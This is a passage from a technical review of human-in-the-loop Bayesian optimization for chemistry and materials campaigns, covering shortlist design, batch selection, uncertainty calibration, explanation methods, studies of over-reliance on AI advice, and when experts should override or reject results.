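The 2024 tests began with simulated experts. The software optimized mathematical functions whose true values the researchers could look up, so they could give a simulated expert any level of skill. A perfect expert always picked the option with the best true result, and an adversarial one always picked the worst. A "trusting" expert always picked the option with the highest acquisition score, which is the same as running the algorithm alone. Others picked the best option with a set probability and otherwise chose at random.

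In tests on randomly generated functions with two variables, no measurement noise and four options per round, the simulated expert had to pick the best option about 75% of the time to beat the algorithm alone. That is hard for a chemist choosing among four plausible experiments. When the noise was 5% of the function's range, the required accuracy fell to 25%, the same as choosing at random. At 10% noise, random choice did better than the algorithm.

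The 75% figure is only a rough guide. The 2023 paper tested skill levels of 25%, 50% and 75%, and if the later tests used the same steps, the true break-even point could be anywhere between 50% and 75%. The definition of skill is also ambiguous. If an expert who "otherwise chooses at random" can still land on the best option, an expert set at 75% picks it 81% of the time, and one set at 25% picks it 44% of the time. Savage and del Rio Chanona treat 25% as random choice, which suggests that they excluded the best option from the random pick.

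The result also varies with the test. In the 2023 paper, which mentions no measurement noise, random choice roughly matched the algorithm on functions with one or two variables. In the 2024 tests with three variables, the expert needed less skill, and noise made little difference. In tests with 2.5% noise and two, five or ten variables, random choice matched or beat the algorithm, but a perfect expert's advantage shrank as the number of variables grew. A chemist tuning ten settings may gain less from choosing well than one tuning two.

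### Why random choice can help

An expert with no knowledge, choosing at random from this shortlist, could match or beat the algorithm because all four options score fairly well and are far enough apart that random choices make the campaign explore more. The algorithm's first choice can also be a mistake. A lucky measurement may make a mediocre region look promising, or the surrogate model's length scale may be too long, which smooths over a narrow peak.

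The results also depend on the shape of the function being optimized. On the Ackley function, which has many small peaks and one much higher than the rest, random choice beat the algorithm even without noise. Savage and del Rio Chanona suggest that the model's length scale was too long there. On the Rastrigin function, whose many peaks sit on a broad bowl, every expert except the adversarial one did about equally well.

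If a laboratory's chemists choose from a varied shortlist and beat the unaided algorithm, some or all of the gain may come from the variety of the list rather than from the chemists' judgment. Comparing the chemists' choices with random picks from the same list would help to separate the two.

### How long the list should be

A longer list is more likely to contain a very good experiment, but also a very bad one. Suppose the true yields of the options vary independently around 75% with a standard deviation of 5 points. Going from three options to six then raises the average yield of the best option from about 79% to 81% and lowers that of the worst from about 71% to 69%. In practice, the extra options tend to have lower acquisition scores, which makes the gain in the best yield smaller.

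When Savage and del Rio Chanona lengthened the list from three options to six on the two-variable Ackley function, most simulated experts improved faster, while the adversarial one did slightly worse. Simulated experts don't get tired or confused, though, and the researchers acknowledge that a person may compare six options less well than three.

The experiments on how list length affects people come from outside the laboratory. In *Give Me a Choice* (Faas, Bergs and colleagues, 2024), 274 online participants oversaw a simulated delivery drone. In each emergency, they saw six possible actions, but only one, two, four or all six were available to choose from, always including the correct one. People with a single available action were faster and more accurate, since they couldn't choose wrongly, but they felt less autonomous and found the work less meaningful. Accuracy seemed to fall as the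 number of available actions rose from two to six, but those differences were not statistically significant. The study didn't test what happens when the best option is missing from the list, which is a constant risk in a laboratory.

In a larger study, *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025), the length of the list changed from one decision to the next. The study asked 1,600 online participants to contain a simulated wildfire by choosing which burning tile to put out. An AI agent scored every burning tile, and the system offered only those within a cutoff of the best score. With the best cutoff, participants did about 30% better than with a free choice of tiles and about 2% better than the AI agent alone, which easily beat unaided people.

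A laboratory could copy this rule by showing more options when their scores are close and fewer when one clearly leads. It would still need to check the options for variety, because a flat region of the acquisition function would otherwise fill the list with near duplicates. It would also have to find its own cutoff, with far fewer campaigns to learn from than the 16,000 games over which Straitouri and colleagues could try many settings.

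### Tests with six engineers

The 2024 paper also reports tests with six chemical engineering postgraduates on two simulated design problems. Each participant chose from the shortlist for 32 rounds, and the researchers compared the results with 32 runs of the algorithm alone. In the first problem, participants chose values for five variables covering the shape and operating conditions of a coiled tube reactor. To keep the task fast, the researchers used a model fitted to 75 detailed flow simulations in place of the reactor. On average, participants found better designs than the algorithm, but their lead shrank over the rounds.

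The second problem was a simulated 200-hour culture of *Arthrospira platensis*, a cyanobacterium that makes the blue pigment phycocyanin. Participants set the light intensity and nitrogen feed in each of four periods, eight variables in all. They again did better on average than the algorithm alone.

This gain can't all be credited to the participants' choices from the shortlist, because they could also choose up to eight of the starting experiments. They mostly used simple patterns, such as constant light or a feed rate that rose or fell steadily, and these worked better than the random profiles in the comparison runs. Much of the improvement came at this stage. No comparison run had the algorithm start from the participants' experiments and then continue alone, so the bioprocess result partly supports letting an expert start the campaign, as Kanarik and colleagues' plasma etching result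 also does.

In one round that the researchers reproduce, all four options had the same acquisition score to three decimal places, and three had identical predictions and uncertainties, probably because the model had no useful data near them. The participant could compare those three only by looking at the light and feed profiles and judging which would suit the organism. An expert is most likely to help in rounds like this, since overriding the algorithm's top choice gives up almost no acquisition score.

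Only six people took part, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. They were also postgraduates working on simulators, so neither test shows how an experienced scientist would do with real cultures or reactors.

### When the expert dislikes every option

The participants' remarks point to a problem that the performance curves don't show. One wished they could say they didn't like any of the solutions, and another asked whether they could stop seeing a particular one. The method lets experts substitute their own experiment, but the researchers turned this off for the tests, so everyone had to pick from the list in every round.

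One participant got around the problem by choosing an option they expected to be bad, explaining, "I'll select it to stop it getting recommended". This can work because the software may keep proposing an option until someone runs it. Running it removes most of the uncertainty about that option and usually lowers its score. With real experiments, though, that can waste a week.

A laboratory can avoid most of this waste by letting the expert reject the whole list and by leaving rejected options out of the next few rounds. Savage and del Rio Chanona suggest that future versions could ensure that new proposals differ from earlier ones. They deliberately left out a way to record dislikes, because a mistaken dislike could steer the search away from the best conditions. A later section discusses how the algorithm should learn from rejections.

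Another participant picked an option "to see more of that type of profile", which is a sensible reason to choose an experiment that may not give the best immediate result. The algorithm can't plan this way because expected improvement measures only the gain expected from the next experiment, but the shortlist lets the expert do so.

### Choosing several experiments at once

When the laboratory runs a batch, the software has to choose experiments that are useful together. The expert picks only one experiment from a shortlist, but the laboratory runs every experiment in a batch, so near duplicates in a batch waste reactor time as well as the expert's attention.

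A common solution is to choose the batch one member at a time. The software picks the best-scoring candidate, pretends to have its result, updates the model and then picks the next. In one version, the pretend result is simply the model's own prediction. Nagaswetha and Pathak show that this leaves every prediction unchanged and reduces only the uncertainty. With no measurement noise, a candidate's standard deviation falls from σ to

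σ′ = σ √(1 − ρ²)

where ρ is now its correlation, given the data so far, with the experiment already chosen. Candidates close to that experiment lose most of their uncertainty, and with it most of their reason to be in the batch.

This dependence causes trouble when an expert strikes out one member. An example is the pyrrolidine reaction before any of the three candidates has been run, with a fourth candidate, D, that is close to B. D has a predicted yield of 69% and a standard deviation of 12. The invented correlations are 0.95 between B and D, 0.5 between A and C, 0.3 between C and each of B and D, and 0.1 between A and B. The laboratory can run two experiments and scores them by the upper confidence bound with β = 2.

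| Candidate | Score at the start | Score once B is in the batch | Score with B struck out and C kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 86.0 | 86.0 | 85.5 |
| B | 94.0 | chosen | struck out |
| C | 90.0 | 89.4 | kept |
| D | 93.0 | 76.5 | 91.9 |

The two highest initial scores belong to B and D, which are nearly the same experiment. Choosing one at a time gives B and then C, because D's score drops sharply once B is in the batch. If the chemist then rejects B, the software should recompute the remaining scores before filling the gap. D scored low only because B was going to cover the same region, so without B its score rises to 91.9 and the batch becomes C and D. Reusing the old scores would instead add A, at 86.0.

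Whether D is a good replacement for B depends on why the chemist struck out B. If the pump can't deliver B's exact flow rate, D is a good replacement. If the chemist expects too much impurity under hot, slow conditions, D is likely to have the same problem, and recalculating the batch will bring that problem back. The software should therefore let the chemist rule out a range of conditions as well as a single experiment.

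Recalculating a batch takes very little time compared with most experiments. In tests by Nagaswetha and Pathak, complete optimization runs that chose batches in this way took less than six seconds. On a test function with six variables, batches of two or three did nearly as well as the same number of experiments chosen one at a time. A review screen could therefore update the rest of the batch each time the expert removes an experiment, before anyone approves the batch.

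However, whether the method works depends on the surrogate model. Gaussian processes respond to a pretend result at once, but the random forests and neural networks in these tests kept proposing the same point. Even refitting the random forest did not fix this, because one pretend result had little influence across 200 decision trees.

The commercial platform in *Citrine Informatics* uses random forests and returns a ranked list of top-scoring candidates, from which the user chooses the final batch. The company says this is deliberate because, with only tens to low hundreds of results, the user may know more than the model about which ingredients are in stock or which synthesis routes the equipment allows. The argument is plausible, but the company reports no test of user-selected batches against automated ones. The user also has to notice when the top candidates are near duplicates, which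 is hard to do by eye when a recipe has many ingredients.

### Including constraints in the choice

An experiment may promise a high yield but fail a quality requirement. The bioprocess framework by Stricker and colleagues, released in June 2026 and revised in November, makes this trade-off visible. Besides the predicted amount of product and its uncertainty, each candidate has an estimated probability of meeting the purity limit. A second surrogate model predicts purity, and for a minimum of 80% the probability is

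P = Φ((μ_purity − 0.80) / σ_purity)

In Stricker and colleagues' demonstration, one candidate had a predicted product concentration of 2,007 milligrams per litre but only a 21% chance of being pure enough, while another had a predicted concentration of 1,083 milligrams per litre and a 94% chance. A standard method for constrained problems multiplies expected improvement by the probability of meeting the limit, which hides this trade-off in a single score. Stricker and colleagues show the two numbers separately, and the expert can also set a minimum probability. They also estimate how well each recipe would hold up if temperature, acidity or feed concentrations drifted from their planned values.

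The expert can change the minimums during the campaign. In the demonstration, the expert at first required only a 60% chance of meeting the purity limit, since few candidates did much better, and chose the five most uncertain recipes that passed. After six rounds, the expert raised the minimum to 90% and excluded recipes whose uncertainty was close to the normal variation between experiments. Only three recipes remained, so the expert reduced the batch from five reactors to three. In this framework, the length of the list therefore depends on the expert's requirements, and an empty list is a signal to relax them or stop.

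With a 60% minimum, two of the five recipes would fail on average if each had exactly a 60% chance of success. This may be acceptable when failure means an impure product, but it would be a poor rule for preventing a dangerous reaction. The framework also doesn't guarantee variety when the expert picks a batch by hand, since the most uncertain recipes may be similar to one another. An optional automatic routine avoids this by spacing its choices apart.

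Stricker and colleagues ran all their tests on a simulator, not on real cell cultures. They tested four artificial experts, each from five random starts. One always chose the most uncertain recipe on the trade-off curve, and another chose the one with the highest prediction. The other two could see the simulator's true values; one chose the best recipe and the other the worst. The expert that chose the true best recipe did best, followed by the one that chose the highest prediction, so greedy selection did not hurt performance on this problem.

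The perfect expert's advantage over ordinary Bayesian optimization, mentioned earlier, is uncertain because the two methods' results are comparable, according to the supplementary material. Stricker and colleagues found a clearer benefit in meeting the purity limit, with stricter minimums leading to fewer violations even though the recipes came from the same kind of surrogate model.

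## Showing predictions, uncertainty and explanations

An expert can judge a shortlist only from what the software displays beside each candidate. Five items matter most: the predicted result, its uncertainty, the acquisition score, the nearest past experiments, and whether the proposal mainly explores or exploits. For candidates A and B in the pyrrolidine reaction, a review screen could look like this. (The conditions and past results are invented.)

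| | Candidate A | Candidate B |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions | 50 °C, 2.0 min, 5 equivalents | 70 °C, 3.3 min, 9 equivalents |
| Predicted yield | 82% | 70% |
| 90% interval | 79 to 85% | 50 to 90% |
| Upper confidence bound | 86 (82 + 4) | 94 (70 + 24) |
| Nearest past experiment | 48 °C, 2.0 min, 5 equivalents: 80% | 55 °C, 2.5 min, 6 equivalents: 76% |

The fourth row splits each score into the prediction and twice the standard deviation. Almost all of A's score comes from its prediction, so running A exploits the existing model. Uncertainty contributes 24 of B's 94 points, so B is an exploratory proposal. A chemist can check the last row against a notebook. B's closest neighbour was 15 °C cooler and used a third less pyrrolidine, so little evidence supports the predicted 70%.

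A ranking alone doesn't show how close the candidates are. If C and B are nearly tied, any practical reason to prefer B would be enough to choose it over C, but someone who sees only the list "A, C, B" can't know about the tie.

Showing only the predicted yields is worse, because A then looks 12 points better than B, which pushes the expert towards greedy choices. The expert also can't tell a surprising result from a model failure. If B yields 85%, the result is 15 points above the prediction but still inside the interval. A yield of 74% from A is only 8 points below the prediction, but that is four standard deviations, so the model is probably wrong about the region where its predictions should be most accurate.

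### Four chemists and a map of the reaction

*CIME4R* (Humer, Nicholls and colleagues, 2024) describes a free web application that displays this kind of information for a whole reaction space. Its main view compresses all the parameters into a two-dimensional map, where similar experiments lie close together, and divides the map into hexagons. The chemist can colour the hexagons by predicted yield or acquisition score. Where the model is uncertain, the map uses fewer colours, so that it doesn't show differences between predictions that the model can't support. The designers rejected a smooth heat map because it would have suggested data where there were none.

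A linked table has a row for each experiment, with a line chart of how its prediction and uncertainty changed from round to round. The table can also show which parameters mattered most to a prediction. A slider shows the map at different points in the campaign.

The researchers tried the tool on a direct arylation, a reaction that joins two aromatic rings. The options were 12 ligands (molecules that bind to the metal catalyst and alter its behaviour), four bases, four solvents, three temperatures and three concentrations, which give 1,728 combinations. A Bayesian optimization program called EDBO had already run a campaign on this reaction, five experiments at a time. The researchers cut off the record of that campaign after cycle 4 and asked four chemists to choose the next five experiments.

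The chemists saw on the map that predictions for three ligands were very uncertain because no one had tried them. Each chemist chose at least one experiment with an untried ligand. They also chose several experiments from the area with the highest acquisition scores; these combined the best ligand so far with the best solvent and base. EDBO exploited the same ligand but tried none of the untried ones. All four chemists felt they would have decided differently without the tool, either by following their intuition or by running EDBO's list unchanged.

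The display changed the chemists' decisions in this case, but Humer and colleagues did not check those decisions against measured yields, so we can't tell whether they were better. EDBO's campaign reached a yield of 100% in cycle 7 with the ligand it was already exploiting. The unused ligands could not have improved on that yield, although they might have been cheaper or more practical. Three of the four chemists also co-wrote the paper. All four reviewed the entire campaign in another case study, and if they did that first, they already knew which ligand would give the highest yield.

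The tool is also hard to learn, and some users struggled even after seeing examples of every feature. Humer and colleagues say its complexity is probably its greatest limitation. A laboratory could get most of the benefit by starting with a plain table like the one above.

### Checking the displayed uncertainty

An interval on a screen is useful only if it is about the right width. In the arylation campaign, the model predicted 67% for one experiment that then yielded 77%. A single miss reveals little, but a laboratory with a few dozen finished experiments can test its model's calibration, which is the agreement between stated uncertainty and how often predictions turn out wrong:

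1. Save the prediction and standard deviation before each experiment. The refitted model has already seen the result, so its later predictions will look too good.
2. Calculate the 90% interval, μ ± 1.645σ, where σ includes measurement noise.
3. Count how many results fall inside their intervals.

Of 40 finished experiments, about 36 should have results inside their 90% prediction intervals, and chance typically moves that count by about two in either direction. If only 28 do, the displayed uncertainty is too small, because with correct intervals and independent errors, a count that low would happen in about one in 2,600 campaigns.

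The count also gives a rough correction. Here 28 of 40 is 70%, and 70% of normally distributed errors lie within 1.04 standard deviations of zero. So 1.645 displayed standard deviations equal about 1.04 real ones, and the real ones are about 1.6 times as large. Applying this to the three original candidates changes which one the software should recommend:

| Candidate | Displayed standard deviation | Expected improvement | Corrected standard deviation | Corrected expected improvement |
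|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2.17 | 3.2 | 2.51 |
| B | 12 | 1.36 | 19.0 | 3.62 |
| C | 6 | 1.53 | 9.5 | 2.88 |

The ranking changes from A, C, B to B, C, A. An expert who trusted the original numbers would have refined known conditions when exploring new ones was more promising.

Before applying any correction, the expert should look at the 12 misses. If most of them fall on the same side of their intervals, the predictions are biased, and wider intervals won't fix that. Some overprediction is normal, because the algorithm picks candidates partly for their high predictions, and some of those predictions are high by mistake. If the misses all involve one solvent, the model is probably missing something about that solvent, and the expert should distrust its predictions only for that solvent.

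If the misses are scattered, the expert can widen the intervals by a factor of 1.6 and have the software recalculate the scores, as a temporary measure until someone refits the model with a different kernel or noise setting. In the meantime, a low prediction is a weaker reason than usual to reject an exploratory candidate. The expert can use the next 20 or so results to check whether the repair worked.

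The check is weak early in a campaign. With 10 finished experiments, correct 90% intervals will contain seven or fewer of the results about 7% of the time, so only gross errors stand out. If all 40 results fall inside their 90% intervals, the uncertainty is probably too large, and the algorithm may be choosing more exploratory experiments than it needs.

### Which parameters drive a proposal

The numbers so far indicate how promising a candidate is, but not which of its settings make it promising. Shapley values, which are used in game theory to divide a team's winnings fairly among its players, can show this. *Explaining Bayesian Optimization by Shapley Values Facilitates Human-AI Collaboration* (Rodemann, Croppi and colleagues, 2024) treats the parameters as the players and the difference between the candidate's acquisition score and the average score as the winnings.

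To find a parameter's share, the software measures how much the average score changes when that parameter takes its proposed value. The change depends on which other parameters are already set, so the software averages over every possible order. With two parameters, temperature (T) and pyrrolidine (P), temperature's share is

φ_T = ½ [v(T) − v(none)] + ½ [v(T and P) − v(P)]

Here v is the average score when the parameters in brackets are set to their proposed values and the others vary. The invented numbers below are for candidate B, with residence time fixed and β = 2.

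| Parameters set to B's values | Average prediction | Average standard deviation | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70 | 4 | 78 |
| Temperature | 71 | 7 | 85 |
| Pyrrolidine | 69 | 6 | 81 |
| Both | 70 | 12 | 94 |

Temperature's share is half of 7 plus half of 13, or 10 points. Pyrrolidine's is half of 3 plus half of 9, or 6 points. The two shares add up to the 16 points by which B's score exceeds the average.

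The upper confidence bound is the sum of a predicted yield and an uncertainty term, so the software can split each variable's share into those two parts. Of temperature's 10 points, 1 comes from a higher predicted yield and 9 come from uncertainty. The algorithm is proposing 70 °C almost entirely because the yield there is uncertain. A chemist who has run this reaction at 70 °C in another project can add those results to the data and skip the experiment. Expected improvement doesn't divide as neatly, because each of its two terms depends on both the prediction and the uncertainty.

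Rodemann and colleagues tested the idea with simulated teams. They used data from 15 people who had worn a soft robotic suit that supports the back during lifting to model how much each person liked different settings. The two settings were the amount of help when lifting and when lowering. One Bayesian optimizer proposed settings, and a second one simulated the human. The simulated human started with 90 data points, while the optimizer proposing settings started with three.

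The team with Shapley values accepted a proposal if the ratio between the two parameters' contributions to the predicted result was within a factor of two of the ratio the simulated human was used to. Otherwise, it used the human's own choice. Rodemann and colleagues compared this team with the algorithm alone, the human alone, a team that intervened every second round, and a team that applied the same rule to the raw settings. Over 40 simulated runs per person, the Shapley team did best for all 15 people, and significantly so for 10.

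The benefit of teaming depended on the simulated human knowing more than the algorithm. When the researchers drastically cut the simulated human's prior data, every team that included it did worse than the algorithm alone. The simulation supports using Shapley values as a signal for when to intervene, but no real person looked at them in this study, and a chemist reading a bar chart of them may not apply any such rule.

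### Rules and side-by-side comparisons

Some experts may prefer an explanation of the whole search to a breakdown of one proposal. *Explainable Bayesian Optimization* (Chakraborty, Wirth and Seifert, 2025) describes software that turns the surrogate model into a short list of rules. The software samples points evenly across the parameter space and uses the model to predict the result at each, with an uncertainty. It groups nearby points whose predictions vary little, then writes a rule for each group from its smallest and largest parameter values. For the pyrrolidine reaction, one rule might be that if the temperature is 45 to 55 °C, the residence time 1.5 to 2.5 minutes and the pyrrolidine 4 to 6 equivalents, the yield is 76 to 84%. The software ranks the rules, giving most weight to how likely each region is to contain a good solution, and keeps only the highest-ranked. A simpler version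 lists which parameters to tune, over what range, and which to leave alone.

On five mathematical test functions, 98% to 99% of the model's predictions fell within the range given by the matching rule. This measures only agreement between the rules and the model. Chakraborty and colleagues warn that if the model is wrong, the rules may describe it accurately but be of little use to the expert. They expect wide ranges in the rules to show that a model fits badly, but a model that fails the coverage check will produce ranges that are too narrow.

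That paper reports no test with users. Chakraborty, Koelle and colleagues (2025), in *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do*, tested explanations on 213 online participants, who tuned an imaginary machine to soft-boil eggs. The machine had six parameters, some fixed for each egg. Participants started from an AI recommendation that was slightly off and had five attempts per egg. They cooked three eggs without explanations, then three with explanations given as rules, a bar chart or a sentence. The share of eggs cooked successfully rose from 29% to 54%, and the format made no significant difference.

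Part of the gain may come from practice, because the eggs without explanations always came first. The explanations also contained much of the answer. For the ostrich egg, the AI recommended a yolk-to-white ratio of 0.8 when the correct value was 0.7, and the explanation included advice to tune it between 0.6 and 0.7. A surrogate model's explanations in a real campaign can't draw on a known correct answer. The researchers found no sign of over-reliance, but all the explanations were truthful, so the study didn't test how people respond to misleading ones.

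Comparative explanations show why an expert might choose one candidate over another. The method in *Comparative Explanations* (Chakraborty, Wirth and Seifert, 2025) samples points close to each of two candidates. It then measures how sensitive the predicted outcomes are to each input, and how sensitive a model of the user's preferences is to each outcome. An input or outcome that matters more near candidate A than near B counts as a reason for A. The user sees a small table of reasons for and against each candidate, with no recommendation.

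This is an odd definition of a reason, because a yield can change sharply with temperature without being better, and a process chemist would often count that sensitivity against the candidate.

Five AI researchers tried the method on an artificial problem, choosing between pairs of candidates 10 times without explanations and then 10 times with them. Their mean score rose from 1.69 to 1.83, matching that of a simulated user who always chose correctly. As in the egg study, the explained choices always came second. The problem had no real-world meaning, so the test excluded any effect of domain knowledge, which is the reason for having a chemist in the loop.

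### Whether explanations help experts catch mistakes

None of these tests gave people a convincing explanation for a bad proposal. The studies that did so come from other kinds of work, and most found that explanations made people more likely to agree with the AI, whether or not it was right.

The clearest numbers come from *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, November 2026), in which 240 members of the public judged used-car prices with an AI that was right 75% of the time. The plainest display showed only the AI's overall advice. Other versions added written explanations, separate assessments from the photographs and the specifications, or both. With explanations and more detail, participants followed correct advice more often (77.4% of the time against 67.8%) but overrode wrong advice less often (35.4% against 43.8%).

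At 75% accuracy, that trade-off is worthwhile because the share of good decisions rises from about 62% to 67%. But if the rates stayed the same, the fuller display would lower that share with an AI that was right less than about 47% of the time. A laboratory can't assume its AI is more accurate than that. On the water-splitting catalyst described earlier, plain Bayesian optimization did slightly worse than random choice, and a more persuasive display would only have made people more likely to follow its advice.

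Participants also treated agreement between the two assessments as proof, although the researchers had made the AI equally accurate whether or not the assessments agreed. Seeing a disagreement did not change their decisions. A screen that shows two surrogate models agreeing on a candidate could mislead a chemist in the same way, especially because both models are trained on the same few experiments.

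Professional training offers only inconsistent protection against wrong AI advice. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), tutors and members of the public saw wrong AI suggestions about teaching decisions. When they saw only the AI's answer, the tutors were wrong 66% of the time and the public 76%. Adding the AI's written reasoning increased over-reliance, and the difference between the groups was no longer significant. Highlighting the relevant passages had no notable effect. In *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* (2025), a study of hospital admission decisions, 10 clinicians followed explained predictions 86% of the time on average, even though some were wrong, and the more experienced clinicians followed them more often. The researchers call this automation bias, although the wrongly predicted cases also seemed harder to judge.

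Explanations can raise confidence without adding much accuracy. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (He, Ying and colleagues, 2026) compared the insulin doses eight clinicians set for 40 cases with those of an expert panel.

| What the clinician saw | Average dose error (units) | Confidence (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Patient data only | 1.14 | 7.18 |
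| Data and AI dose | 1.01 | 7.79 |
| Data, AI dose and explanation | 0.89 | 8.49 |

The last change in accuracy was not statistically significant. In 10 further cases, the researchers secretly replaced the explanations with scrambled ones. The benefit, measured by accuracy and confidence together, then shrank or reversed, most of all for the junior clinicians. They had evidently been reading the explanations, but they couldn't reliably tell sound ones from scrambled ones.

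Explanations helped neurosurgeons even less. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 systematic review by Mishra and colleagues, cites a study of 35 neurosurgeons whose diagnostic accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and to 88.5% with the addition of a heat map of the relevant image areas. Of the decisions they changed because of the heat map, 31% changed for the worse. The review also cites a meta-analysis in which AI assistance improved performance but explanations added no further improvement.

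Explanations seem to help when they point to something the expert can verify. In *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool*, a 2025 study of genetic diagnosis, one heat map drew attention to the downward slant of a patient's eyes, a classic sign of Noonan syndrome. Clinicians who saw it improved more on that case than those who saw only the AI's correct answer. This is a single, selected example, but it is consistent with the tutoring study, where highlighted passages did less harm than written arguments.

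A chemist can check the nearest past experiments shown on a laboratory screen by looking them up. A language model's written reasoning is much harder to check and may not describe the choice accurately. In Akke and colleagues' tests, for example, models wrote about exploring but rarely did it. A sensible default is therefore to show the prediction, its interval and the neighbouring results first, and to show any written rationale only when the expert asks for it.

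## Deciding when to override a recommendation

Experts usually want to override a recommendation for one of two kinds of reason. They may have outside information, for example that a reagent is impure, an instrument has failed, nobody can make the proposed compound, or the experiment has a cost that the objective leaves out. Or they may draw a different conclusion from the data the model was fitted to, and so expect a different result from the next experiment.

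An expert has a stronger reason to override a recommendation when they have information the model lacks than when they interpret the same data differently. The model can't account for missing information, however good its statistics are, but applying the same rule to a few dozen numbers every time is what software does best.

Outside information is also easy to include in the calculation. Suppose the chemist running the pyrrolidine reaction doubts that the pump can hold candidate B's flow rate. A failed run brings no improvement, so the chemist can multiply B's expected improvement by the chance that the run will be usable. With the corrected uncertainties from the calibration example, the expected improvement was 3.62 for B and 2.88 for C. The chemist should therefore switch to C if B's chance of a usable run is below about 80%. The chemist should not make this adjustment for doubt about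 B's yield, because B's large standard deviation already accounts for it.

A chemist's objection can draw on information the model lacks, or it can be a different reading of the same data. The model contains no chemistry, so the fact that excess pyrrolidine can replace both fluorine atoms in the starting material is outside information. A chemist's sense that the conditions look too harsh is only a different reading until the chemist can say what would go wrong.

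### Checking samples and measurements

Information that the algorithm lacks can be very valuable. In *More trustworthy Bayesian optimization of materials properties by adding humans*, Tiihonen, Filstroff and colleagues (2022) used data from a real campaign to simulate a search for the most stable film composition among perovskites, crystalline materials used in solar cells. They measured stability by how little a film's colour changed under heat, humidity and light. In one region of compositions, the films seemed almost as stable as the best ones, but many were badly made and their stability measurements were invalid. The algorithm received only these measurements and often settled on that region. An experienced scientist can often spot such films by their colour and unevenness.

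The software asks for a person's opinion only when nobody has judged a similar composition and the predicted stability changes quickly nearby. A second surrogate model uses these opinions to predict film quality everywhere, on a scale from −1 (good) to 1 (bad). The software then multiplies each candidate's acquisition score by

P = 1 / (1 + exp(μ_human / β))

Here μ_human is the predicted quality and β sets how sharply the score falls. If β were 0.25, for example, a candidate would keep 98% of its score at a predicted quality of −1, half at 0 and 2% at 1.

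Over 25 repeated searches, Bayesian optimization with human opinions got closer to the true optimum in 15 rounds than ordinary Bayesian optimization did in 100. It used human opinions on only 5% of the samples, and getting opinions on all of them added little. *More Robust Bayesian Optimization of Materials with Humans in the Loop* (Tiihonen, Filstroff and colleagues, 2024) reports later simulations that used human opinions on about 7% of samples. Only 2% of samples then came from the low-quality region, compared with 25% without human help. A laboratory that tracked only the best stability value would have missed this benefit, because the false optimum scored almost as well as the real one.

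The 2022 searches used a model fitted to the researchers' grades of film photographs in place of a person. The model returned a grade for every query and always gave the same composition the same grade, so a real inspector would probably help somewhat less.

A good sample can still give a misleading measurement. Most campaigns reduce the raw data to one number, such as the position of the highest peak in a spectrum. *Active oversight and quality control in standard Bayesian optimization for autonomous experiments* (Harris, Vasudevan and Liu, 2024) shows two materials whose highest peaks lie at 415 and 418 nanometres. One peak is lopsided and the other has an extra shoulder. These shapes point to different physics, but the optimizer receives only two nearly identical numbers.

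In their method, an expert looks at the raw spectra after every nine experiments and scores each spectrum from 1 to 10. A second surrogate model predicts the scores for untried conditions, and the search avoids conditions with a predicted score of 3 or less. In a test on artificial data, the researchers distorted the spectra for inputs between 0.3 and 0.6, and the method placed the bad region at 0.3 to 0.59.

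They also replayed a real campaign that had grown thin films of tungsten diselenide by varying four settings. With quality scores based on a ranking of 108 real spectra, the search learned most of how the settings affected the film within 50 simulated experiments. Without the scores, it barely improved in 200 and did worse than random choice. The comparison probably overstates the human contribution, because both searches always chose the most uncertain conditions, which wastes many experiments when unconstrained.

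Software can take over some of these checks. In *Quality-Controlled Active Learning via Gaussian Processes for Robust Structure-Property Learning* (2026), an automatic filter tested how well a physical model fitted each microscope measurement, and the search with this filter consistently beat one without it. The filter handles degraded spectra but not yet other faults, such as drift in position. Torresi and Friederich (2025), in *Multi-stage Bayesian optimisation for dynamic decision-making in self-driving labs*, give the optimizer measurements from intermediate stages of a process, so it can respond to problems an expert would otherwise have to notice. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) recommends using validated software for routine operational checks and leaving judgments, such as how to model noise, to people.

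### Rejecting a result

So far, the expert's opinion of finished experiments has mainly steered later proposals. An expert can also reject a result by removing it from the data. This changes the surrogate model and may change every later recommendation, whereas rejecting a proposal loses at most the information from one experiment. Tiihonen and colleagues keep the results from bad films in the data and only lower the scores of similar candidates, while Harris and colleagues filter bad data out.

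Chemists should discard a result only for a reason that would apply whether the value was high or low, such as a blocked pump, and not because the yield was disappointing. Suppose the measurement noise has a standard deviation of 3 points, and a chemist repeats any run that comes out more than 3 points below its true average, keeping only the first value that passes. The recorded yields will then be about 0.9 points too high on average. Where the noise is 6 points, the same habit raises them by about 3 points, so the model will start to favour noisy conditions.

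If a result is surprising but nobody can find a fault, the best response is to repeat the experiment and keep both values. *Digitizing chemical discovery with a Bayesian explorer for interpreting reactivity data* (Mehr, Caramelli and Cronin, 2023) describes a robotic system that ran 550 reactions and used the failures as well as the successes. The system repeated two well-known reactions, the Wittig and the Mannich, to check that the first outcomes were not anomalies.

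Sometimes a measurement is sound but is assigned to the wrong sample. *False-science induction in autonomous scientific discovery* (Liang and Liu, 2026) simulates this by swapping results between records. The set of measured values stays the same, so checking ranges or averages can't reveal the error. A model tested on other records from the same faulty archive can still look accurate.

The effect depended on the pattern of the swaps. In a search for better fluorescent proteins, swaps that made one poor group of proteins look good drew 36 to 47 of 500 experiments into that group, compared with about 3 under random selection. The same number of swaps made at random drew almost none. A block of samples shifted on a plate is therefore more dangerous than scattered typing errors.

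An expert may notice that a batch concentrates on one family of samples for no obvious chemical reason. Liang and Liu compare the family's share of the proposed batch with its share of all candidates and hold back proposals when the ratio is unusually high. This check blocked nearly all the misdirected protein experiments when they specified the affected group in advance. Without that knowledge, it blocked about two-thirds and raised false alarms, because a successful search also concentrates on certain samples. After an alarm, the laboratory should check plate maps and sample labels before running the batch. If the labels are wrong, it should correct them and keep the measurements.

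Experts can also add their own beliefs to the model. *Human-In-the-Loop for Bayesian Autonomous Materials Phase Mapping* (2023) describes a system that lets experts draw a boundary between crystal structures, which changes the predictions, or mark a region of interest, which changes only where the system measures next. An expert who is unsure should probably mark a region, because that is easier to undo.

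### What chemists choose without an algorithm

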